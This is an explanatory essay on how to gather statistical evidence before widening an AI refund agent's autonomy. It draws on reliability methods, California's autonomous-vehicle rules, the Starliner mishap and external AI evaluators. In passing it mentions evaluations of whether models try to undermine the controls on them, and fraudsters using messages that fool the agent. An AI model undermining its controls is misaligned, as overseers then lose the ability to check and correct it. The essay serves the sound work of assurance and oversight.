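Some statistical methods let testers check the results as often as they like. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to bound the probability that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below a threshold they set in advance, provided the test cases are independent draws from a fixed mix. The retailer could use this to judge whether its table of failure modes is complete enough, which would be more exact than waiting for a round of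 tests that adds no new rows.

Two corrections raise the number of clean reviews required. If planted errors show that clerks catch only half of the agent's mistakes, 600 clean reviews support an error limit of 1%, and the retailer needs 1,200 to support 0.5%. The requirement also applies separately to each main product group. At 600 each, five groups need 3,000 clean refunds, which takes 15 days if claims are evenly spread. But a group that makes up 2% of claims gets only four refunds a day and needs 150 days. The retailer can leave such a group with the clerks and let the agent advance on the others.

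### Serious failures

The retailer needs 300,000 clean cases to support the limit of 1 serious failure in 100,000 refunds. At 200 refunds a day, that takes 1,500 days, or just over four years. At 5,000 a day, it takes 60 days, but the agent could pay out as much as $150 million in that time. The retailer would therefore have to allow broad use before it had most of the evidence it wants.

A long trial helps little if the volume is low. Sixty days at 200 refunds a day make 12,000 refunds. If none involves a serious failure, they support an upper limit of 1 serious failure in 4,000 refunds. An agent with ten times the target failure rate would still have a 30% chance of completing the trial without a serious failure.

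Engineers faced this problem with flight software long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli of NASA, 1993) considers software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper also examines a popular shortcut, which is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. For one program, the trend reached the required rate only after 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

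Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) restate it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, pointing out that confidence that a system will run without trouble for much longer than it has been observed has to come mostly from what people knew beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that they are 20% better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars. More common events take far fewer miles to measure, and 1.6 million miles without a reported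 crash would be enough to show that the cars match the human crash rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone, and recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

The number of clean tests needed grows further if a mistaken approval would be very harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator that starts with even odds on whether a model is safe and treats an unsafe deployment as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs at least 915 clean tests to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 to rule out 1 in 10,000.

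Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that work slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The refund agent is one, since a sandbox could run 300,000 simulated refunds in days. Judging the results at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, though software could do much of this by checking payments against the known facts of each simulated claim. The larger obstacle is that the rule of three applies only when the test cases are drawn from the same mix as real ones. A clean run of 300,000 would therefore support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 only against simulated fraudsters.

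### California's mileage requirements

California faces the same difficulty with driverless cars, and its current permit rules set a minimum that the regulator knows isn't proof. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), 200,000 of the million miles that heavy vehicles must complete across both phases have to be in California.

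By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash put the upper limit on the crash rate at 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the reported crash rate Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. For deaths, the limit would be more than 2,700 times the human rate. A test of this length can therefore reveal that a car crashes often, but it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

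The state relies on other evidence for the rest. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, and report system failures and hard braking. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size or speed, or the locations and weather in which it operates. The retailer can likewise treat its 600 refunds as a minimum that a poor agent would probably fail to meet.

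### Adding what the retailer already knows

The rule of three uses only the number of trouble-free cases. A retailer whose specialists have spent weeks attacking its agent without success knows more about the agent than a retailer that has done no tests, even if both have seen 1,000 trouble-free refunds. Bayesian methods take account of this difference by starting with a degree of belief and updating it as evidence arrives.

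Strigini (2025) illustrates why the starting belief matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is in the worse group. Safe flights reduce that risk quickly, because a model with an accident rate of 1 in 100 would soon have an accident.

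Experts usually have to supply a complete distribution of beliefs about the failure rate, and few can justify one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires only a single statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000", and calculates the worst result consistent with it. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

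Let y be the claimed limit and x the remaining doubt. Before any use, the worst-case probability that the next case fails is x + y − xy, which is roughly the doubt itself. After n clean cases it is the largest value, over all z above y, of

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The worst case puts all of the expert's confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt at a single higher rate, z. This rate is high enough to add to the risk but low enough that n cases could plausibly pass without a failure. If the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure on the next case starts at about 1 in 95 and falls to about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 cases without a failure.

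The table applies the formula to the refund agent, with y set at 1 serious failure in 100,000.

| Confidence before use that the agent meets the target | Before any refunds | After 1,000 clean refunds | After 12,000 clean refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 97,000 |

These figures look much better than the 1 in 4,000 that the rule of three gives for 12,000 refunds, but they measure something different, the worst-case average over the retailer's uncertainty. They are also only as reliable as the number in the first column, and a team that wants its agent approved will be tempted to enter 99%. Successful defence against known attacks might justify 50%, but I doubt it justifies 90% for an agent that people will keep trying to defraud.

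The method also assumes that reviewers notice every failure and that the cases are representative and independent. However long the clean record, the result never improves on the claimed limit y unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being free of faults. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the result to predict a long run of cases, because the worst case for the next refund differs from the worst case for the next 10,000.

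Even under favourable assumptions, the reduction in testing needed for very rare failures is limited. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. With this method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are about 100 times safer than the target needs 69 million miles of road testing instead of 275 million. The paper recommends combining road tests with other forms of verification.

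### Letting exposure grow with the record

Before each increase in volume, a retailer may only need to show a high probability that nothing serious will happen during the next few weeks, rather than prove a rate of 1 in 100,000. It could then use those weeks to collect evidence for the following step. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this reasoning is sound. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future use for which a clean record supports a chosen probability of no mishap. It equals k times the past use, where k depends on how confident people were at the start that the system would practically never fail.

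The table gives their values for a 95% probability of no mishap, applied to an agent with 12,000 clean refunds.

| Starting confidence | k | Further refunds supported | Time at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 2,400 | Half a day |
| 82% | 1 | 12,000 | 2.4 days |
| 92% | 5 | 60,000 | 12 days |
| 95% | 100 | 1,200,000 | 240 days |

In the last row, the starting confidence is as high as the result, so the 12,000 refunds added almost nothing. The method is more useful in the middle rows, where modest starting confidence and a clean record together support a limited period of further use.

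The horizon is an amount of use, so higher volume uses it up in fewer days. At 200 refunds a day, 12,000 further refunds last 60 days, which gives clerks time to notice a problem. At 5,000 a day, they last less than two and a half days. An intermediate step at 1,000 a day would last 12 days. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect when a car maker expands its fleet, and suggest raising production in stages so that the horizon doesn't become too short.

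These calculations make the demanding assumptions that neither the system nor its use changes and that future cases resemble past ones. An agent therefore can't carry its whole record over to a higher refund cap, because a $500 refund attracts different fraudsters from a $50 one. A single mishap also removes all the confidence the record has built up. This is reasonable in early use, but even an agent whose failure rate exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first 10,000 refunds and a 50% chance within about 70,000, which is two weeks of broad use.

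"Practically never fail" is also much stricter than the retailer's target. An agent with a serious failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 45% chance of at least one such failure in 60,000 refunds. To use the third row, the retailer would need to be 92% confident in a rate of something like 1 in 10 million. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for simple, well-verified safety monitors in controlled settings, such as a self-driving vehicle in a mine. A payment service that sends money only to the card used for the order is simple enough to verify. It would stop payments to strangers, but a dishonest customer could still get a refund they aren't owed. For fraud as a whole, the retailer can use this method to justify small increases in volume, but probably not the jump from 200 to 5,000.

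### When cases are not independent

All these counts are valid only if each case is a separate test. Refund claims often arrive in groups, for instance when a faulty batch of kettles produces 50 nearly identical complaints. If the agent handles the first one correctly, it will probably handle the other 49 correctly too, so they add little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 600 refunds count as about 100. The upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 3%, and the retailer needs about 3,500 clean refunds to bring it back to 0.5%. If the correlation were 1, the 600 refunds would count as 12. The correction is approximate when failures are rare. The retailer also can't measure the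 correlation from a clean record, so it has to estimate the value from sandbox errors or assume a cautious one.

Published safety results often omit the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted separate challenges with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can go directly into a calculation that assumes independent trials. A reported 0% without the number of cases is even weaker evidence, since it could mean no failures in 20 attempts or a small failure rate rounded down.

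*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where a failure changes the chance that the next run also fails. Fraud requires a model of this kind because fraudsters will repeat a trick many times once it works. The agent could therefore process 12,000 refunds without a serious failure and then have 50 in an afternoon.

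### Copies share their faults

The retailer may run 25 copies of the agent to handle 5,000 refunds a day. Twenty-five valves are unlikely to all fail on the same day, because they differ in wear and manufacture. But copies of an agent have the same model and instructions, so a message that fools one will probably fool the others. Running more copies therefore collects cases faster but doesn't make the copies less likely to fail together.

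Using separately written versions of a program helps less than people tend to expect. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 such versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than if their faults had been independent. Programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

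The same error could make a second AI reviewer look much more useful than it is. Suppose the agent would make a serious mistake in 1 refund in 300, and a second model misses 1 in 300 of the mistakes in its own tests. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 90,000, close to the retailer's target, so about 900 clean cases for each model would seem to give as much assurance as 300,000. But if the messages that cause the agent's mistakes also cause the reviewer to miss them, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 300. The retailer has to measure how often the reviewer catches mistakes the agent has actually made.

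### Near misses and the size of losses

A second layer of protection can reduce the amount of evidence needed. The rate of serious failures is then the rate at which the agent orders a fraudulent payment, multiplied by the share of those payments that get past the checks behind it. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean refunds show with 95% confidence that the agent orders a fraudulent payment at most 1 time in 1,000, and 300 blocked payments show with the same confidence that the checks miss at most 1 in 100. Together, the two bounds give at least 90% confidence that the rate of serious failures is at most 1 in 100,000. Specialists in the sandbox can supply the 300 payments by finding messages that fool the agent, though real fraudsters may find messages that lead to payments the checks are less likely to stop.

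British regulators used a similar division of labour for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was low enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Later tests gave high confidence that the software met this less strict requirement.

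Every fraudulent payment that the checks block is a near miss, and near misses are far more common than serious failures. Counting them lets the retailer notice a worsening agent in days instead of years. A simple count of failures omits both the near misses and the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can either brake unnecessarily or miss a real hazard. It shows that records which don't distinguish between these errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. The retailer should record whether each error was an overpayment, a double payment or a payment to a fraudster, and in which product group it happened. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, similarly estimates a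 separate failure rate for each situation.

The retailer should also record the size of each loss. The targets allow 25 wrong refunds a day in broad use. If these average $60 each, ordinary errors cost $1,500 a day. Suppose a fraudster who finds a working trick repeats it 200 times at $500 before anyone notices, and the retailer counts the whole run as one serious failure. Each run costs $100,000. The targets permit one serious failure every 20 days, so these losses average $5,000 a day, more than three times the cost of ordinary errors, even though serious failures are 500 times rarer. An alarm that suspends payments after ten similar claims would cut the $5,000 to $250. The retailer can test such an alarm in an afternoon, without knowing how often fraudsters fool the agent.

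## Moving from limited to broad autonomy, and who decides

Suppose the refund agent has finished 60 days of limited use, with 12,000 refunds, few errors and no serious failure. The retailer now wants to raise the cap from $50 to $500, increase the volume from 200 refunds a day to 5,000, and have the agent handle disputes that last for weeks. The trial supports some of these changes much better than others, so the retailer should decide on each one separately.

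### More cases, new cases and longer tasks

| Widening | Example | What the trial already shows | What the retailer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same cases | 1,000 refunds a day, still up to $50 | The error rate on this mix of claims | Evidence that alarms and clerks can keep up |
| New kinds of case | Refunds of up to $500 | That the caps and the payment connection work | Sandbox tests and an approval queue for the new cases |
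| Longer tasks | A three-week dispute over a lost parcel | How well the agent handles short claims | Tests of whole disputes from start to finish |

Paying more refunds of the same kind doesn't by itself make any one of them more likely to be wrong, but clerks check a smaller share of them. Checking 5,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take 167 hours, so clerks have to check a sample. If a new fault affects 1 refund in 1,000, the agent makes five such errors a day, but clerks who check 5% of refunds see one only every four days on average.

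A higher refund cap brings in claims for laptops and winter coats, as well as fraudsters who wouldn't bother with $50. Good results on one kind of work may not predict good results on another, even for the same model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Models kept improving at work such as coding, where a program can check the answer, but they were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Similarly, a program can check whether a refund agent's customer returned a laptop within 30 days, but deciding whether the customer or the courier cracked its screen takes judgement.

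### How errors add up over long tasks

Suppose each step of a task has a probability p of an error that spoils the whole task, independently of the other steps. The chance that a task of n steps fails is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would fail about 2% of 20-step tasks and 18% of 200-step tasks. A simple refund might take five steps, so the agent would fail 0.5% of those, which is the retailer's target. It could therefore pass its trial on simple refunds and still fail almost one in five disputes that take 200 steps.

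To fail only 0.5% of 200-step disputes, the agent can make an error on at most 1 step in 40,000. Counting steps instead of disputes doesn't make this easier to show, because by the rule of three the retailer needs 120,000 error-free steps, or 600 complete disputes.

The steps in a real dispute aren't independent, which can make an early error less harmful or more harmful. If the agent has the wrong order number, the customer may point it out before it does any harm. But if the agent records the wrong parcel as lost, its messages to the courier, the warehouse and the customer will be consistent with each other but wrong. Only tests of whole disputes show which effect is stronger.

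The retailer can also shorten the stretches in which the agent works alone. If a clerk checks the facts of a 200-step dispute every 20 steps and catches and corrects 90% of the errors, the failure rate falls from 18% to about 2%. That is still four times the target, but it takes only ten checks.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and an interview in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities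 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

It would be easy to read this as permission to leave an agent alone for 27 hours. But the 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. The model also fails half of the tasks of that length. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of human work in a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks:

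| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.5% | 12 minutes |
| 99.999% | 1.4 seconds |

The retailer can't use this table to set limits, because the constant risk it assumes is a simplification and models sometimes fail easy tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The table only illustrates how much longer a 50% horizon can be than the tasks that are safe to delegate. The last two rows correspond to the retailer's targets for wrong refunds and serious failures.

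A 50% success rate can still be very useful if it's easy to tell success from failure. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run an agent four times, discard the failures, and have a 94% chance of getting at least one working program, provided the attempts are independent. The retailer can't discard a bad refund in the same way once it has reached a fraudster.

### Starliner

NASA's experience with Starliner shows how an agency can collect the right evidence in a staged programme and still make the wrong decision. Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA wanted two different spacecraft for this job, Starliner and SpaceX's Crew Dragon, so that a fault in one wouldn't leave the country without a way to reach the station. Starliner was to fly without a crew, then with a test crew, and then in regular service.

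The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes at length from NASA's investigation, reports that early tests, before the capsule first flew, had shown a risk of the thrusters getting hotter than their qualification limits. On the first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time. It used so much fuel that it could not reach the station, and ten thrusters failed. NASA and Boeing's review of that flight also examined a second coding error and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground.

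In August 2021, 13 of the 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck shut during a countdown, and engineers had to replace the service module, which holds that system. The second uncrewed flight took place in May 2022 and reached the station, but three thrusters failed on the way.

In a letter that NASASpaceflight published, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later criticised how the agency and Boeing had closed these problems. He wrote that investigators often stopped at the direct cause, applied a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly", and that some investigations got even the direct cause wrong. After those investigations, NASA accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

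Schedule pressure made it harder to stop and investigate, because a year-long test is hard to propose when launch is only a few months away. During the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. According to SpaceQ, the investigators found that this "persistent proximity to launch" restricted risk-reduction work and wore people out.

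Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement, including the ability to move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Seven of the capsule's eight helium manifolds also leaked during the mission.

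NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could return in Starliner. Some participants felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One told investigators that voicing opposing views felt like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. During the descent another thruster failed, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction. If that one had failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days.

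The office in charge of the programme first investigated itself. NASA then appointed an independent team in February 2025 and published the team's report, with 61 recommendations, on 19 February 2026. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's weak systems engineering, which let thrusters operate outside their qualification limits, and a culture that put the success of both suppliers ahead of technical rigour.

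Two uncrewed test flights had served their purpose by revealing thruster failures while nobody was aboard. NASA let Starliner advance anyway, whereas the Åsgard compressor had to stay on land for more tests even after running well for months. Starliner is only one case, and hindsight makes its warnings look clearer than they were. But NASA could have seen the heat problem at the time, because it was on record more than four years before the crewed flight.

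### Starliner's way back

NASA moved Starliner back a stage in November 2025, when a contract change limited the next flight, Starliner-1, to cargo. NASA also cut Boeing's guaranteed flights from six to four. By June 2026, engineers had closed 22 of the 28 in-flight anomalies from the crewed mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

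In late September, NASA planned to launch Starliner-1, an uncrewed cargo flight, in December or January (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026), with a crewed flight to follow in mid-2028. A month later, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) dated the cargo flight to January 2027. Engineers now attribute the thruster failures to heat that partly vaporised the oxidiser and to valve seals that swelled and blocked its flow. Heat barriers and other changes by Boeing lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F in ground tests.

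The cargo flight will test these changes in space, provide data for qualification and help identify remaining risks. But Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA and Boeing will complete the redesigned thruster valve only after that flight, so under the current plan, the first astronauts to fly again will depend on a valve that the cargo flight did not test. Boeing plans to test the new valve extensively before then, and those tests need to reproduce the heat and firing patterns of a real approach to the station.

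### Rules for a gate

The Starliner case suggests that nobody should widen an agent's autonomy while an anomaly remains unexplained. Applying this rule to a language model requires a practical definition of "explained", because nobody can yet trace most of a model's decisions to a cause the way engineers can examine a swollen seal. The retailer could count an anomaly as explained when its engineers can reproduce it, predict which claims will trigger it and show that a fix prevents it.

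Some anomalies will never recur in testing. Suppose the agent once sent a refund for the wrong order, and engineers can't make it happen again in 1,000 attempts. Instead of waiting indefinitely, the retailer can have the payment service reject any refund that doesn't match the order in the customer's claim. The retailer should then record the failure as contained but unexplained. Without such a control, the agent stays at its current stage.

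As with its first targets, the retailer has to write the criteria before it sees the results. They should include who has to prove what. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the agent keeps its current level of autonomy, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous to justify withholding more.

An organization that gives an agent more autonomy must be able to reduce it again at once. Wilmore and Williams could wait for a safe ride home because NASA had a second spacecraft, although the aim of having two suppliers had also distorted NASA's judgement about Starliner. The retailer's backup is its clerks. If a clerk settles a claim in five minutes, cutting the agent from 5,000 refunds a day back to 200 creates 400 hours of work a day, enough for 50 people. A retailer that has dismissed its clerks can still switch off the agent, but thousands of customers will wait for their money, and its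 managers will therefore be reluctant to do it.

Finally, the person who decides shouldn't have a personal stake in the answer. Witnesses told NASA's investigators that managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. A product manager who has promised the board savings from the refund agent is in the same position. A fraud manager whose bonus depends only on fraud losses has the opposite problem, because that manager can refuse the agent every promotion without reducing the bonus. The retailer's head of internal audit may be a better choice, if neither savings nor fraud losses affect the auditor's pay.

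### Who decides about AI models

AI developers mostly make this decision about their own models. OpenAI has given outside organisations early versions of its models to test since GPT-4, but these tests supplement the ones it runs under its own safety framework. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' written reasoning. The companies also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

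Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test of these terms, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

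METR also had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it. One reason to trust that reading is that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, it depends on companies for access to their models.

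OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four outside organizations that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

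OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the pilot far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire external auditors under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. They have until 31 December to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team, and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then,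 but auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Who | Access | Power to stop a release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Yes | Its own choice |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six staff | None announced | Anthropic can redact but not veto; METR can disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Limited scope, six people for four months | None announced | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Apollo can explain its limits |
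| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests, for six weeks | None announced | OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Auditors under the accord | Not in the listed commitments | Not in the listed commitments | Not in the listed commitments |

None of these outsiders has announced that it can stop a release, so they inform the decision but don't make it. Their reports can still embarrass a company that makes a bad decision, especially if the outsiders can publish them before the release. An auditor has less reason to embarrass a company that chooses and pays it.

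Outside evaluators should also have access during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version can miss harm from a model the developer already uses internally, and reveals little about how the company monitors its models and responds to problems. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work, but NASA's experience with Starliner supports the argument. Under its hands-off contract, NASA didn't learn enough about the capsule to judge it at the end. The retailer's auditor should therefore be able to read claims, payment logs and incident reports throughout the trial, instead of receiving a summary from the product team on the last day.

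### The cost of delay

Delay also costs money and can cause harm. While Starliner is delayed, Crew Dragon is the only American spacecraft in service that can carry astronauts to the station, and NASA has decided to buy up to six more Dragon missions. The station is due to retire in 2030, so Starliner has little time left to be useful there. The remaining Atlas V rockets that launch Starliner also contain parts that age. NASA had good reason throughout to want a second spacecraft.

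The cost of delaying the refund agent's expansion is easier to estimate. Moving from 200 to 5,000 refunds a day would save 400 hours of clerks' work, or $10,000 a day at $25 an hour, so two more months of trial would cost about $600,000. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.3% wrong, each day of delay also leads to about 34 extra wrong refunds.

These savings have to cover the agent's losses. With the loss sizes assumed earlier, ordinary errors at the target rate cost $1,500 a day and serious failures cost $5,000. If an alarm stops a run of fraud after ten claims, the $5,000 falls to $250. The next table shows what happens if serious failures are ten times as common as the target allows.

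| | Savings a day | Losses a day | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target, no alarm | $10,000 | $6,500 | Gain of $3,500 |
| On target, with alarm | $10,000 | $1,750 | Gain of $8,250 |
| Ten times the target, no alarm | $10,000 | $51,500 | Loss of $41,500 |
| Ten times the target, with alarm | $10,000 | $4,000 | Gain of $6,000 |

The retailer therefore gains more from testing the alarm than from extending the trial. This calculation holds only if the retailer bears the full cost of its mistakes. It omits the harm to a customer whose address the agent reveals to a stranger, and that customer gets none of the savings.

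The retailer should consider the cost of delay when it sets the criteria, before the trial begins. If waiting costs it $10,000 a day, it may reasonably accept a shorter trial with tighter caps. It shouldn't later use that loss as a reason to overlook a failed criterion.

Gates can also turn into bureaucracy. During Starliner's crewed flight, the mission's management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision on how the crew would return was made there. Meanwhile, technical teams lacked time to analyse the data, and more meetings would not have helped them.

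The retailer should have few gates, so that they stay useful. A new kind of case, a longer task or a fivefold rise in volume needs one, but going from 200 refunds a day to 220 doesn't. The retailer can also test a gate by giving the auditor a file with a deliberate flaw, such as a product group with too few refunds, and checking that the auditor refuses to sign it.

### The refund agent's promotion and demotion

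The retailer could widen the agent's autonomy in four steps, mostly changing one thing at a time.

| Step | Criteria for taking it | Most the agent can pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Up to 1,000 refunds a day of at most $50 | At most three wrong refunds in 1,550 for each main product group; no serious failure; every anomaly explained or contained | $50,000 |
| 2. Also up to 200 refunds a day of $50 to $500, with a clerk's approval | 12 days at step 1 without a serious failure; sandbox tests passed on expensive items, with specialists trying to steal $500 | $150,000, if clerks approve everything |
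| 3. The agent pays those 200 larger refunds itself | At most three wrong refunds in 1,550 for each main product group, among the larger refunds alone | $150,000 |
| 4. Broad use, with 5,000 refunds a day of at most $500 | No unexplained anomalies; payment checks have blocked 300 staged frauds of up to $500 without a miss; staff have rehearsed the alarm and the way back | $2.5 million |

If the larger refunds fall evenly into five product groups, the 7,750 reviews that the third step needs take 39 days. The fourth step still greatly increases possible losses. But if refunds average $60, a normal day's total is only $300,000, so the payment service could stop all payments once the day's total reaches $400,000. That would cut the worst case by 84% and rarely affect honest customers. Clerks keep handling long disputes until the agent has passed tests on complete ones.

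In broad use, clerks check a random 250 refunds a day and every exception. The retailer should fix the conditions for demotion at the same time as the criteria for promotion:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious failure | Claims of that kind go back to the approval queue until staff explain or contain the failure |
| Four serious failures within 20 days | The whole agent returns to limited use |
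| 12 or more wrong refunds in a random sample of 1,000 | The whole agent returns to limited use |
| Clerks catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Volume falls to 1,000 a day until checking improves |
| The payment log or the fraud alarm stops working | All payments stop until it works again |

A single serious failure brings a milder response than in limited use, where it halted all payments. At the higher volume, an agent that exactly meets the target failure rate has one serious failure every 20 days on average, so halting payments each time would make broad use impractical. Such an agent has about a 2% chance of four or more serious failures in a given 20-day period, while an agent with ten times the target rate would almost certainly have that many.

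The sample of 1,000 takes four days to collect. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would reach 12 wrong refunds by chance in about one sample in 180, or once every two years. An agent whose error rate had risen to 2% would reach 12 in 98% of samples. The retailer should first use the planted errors to adjust the count for errors that clerks miss.

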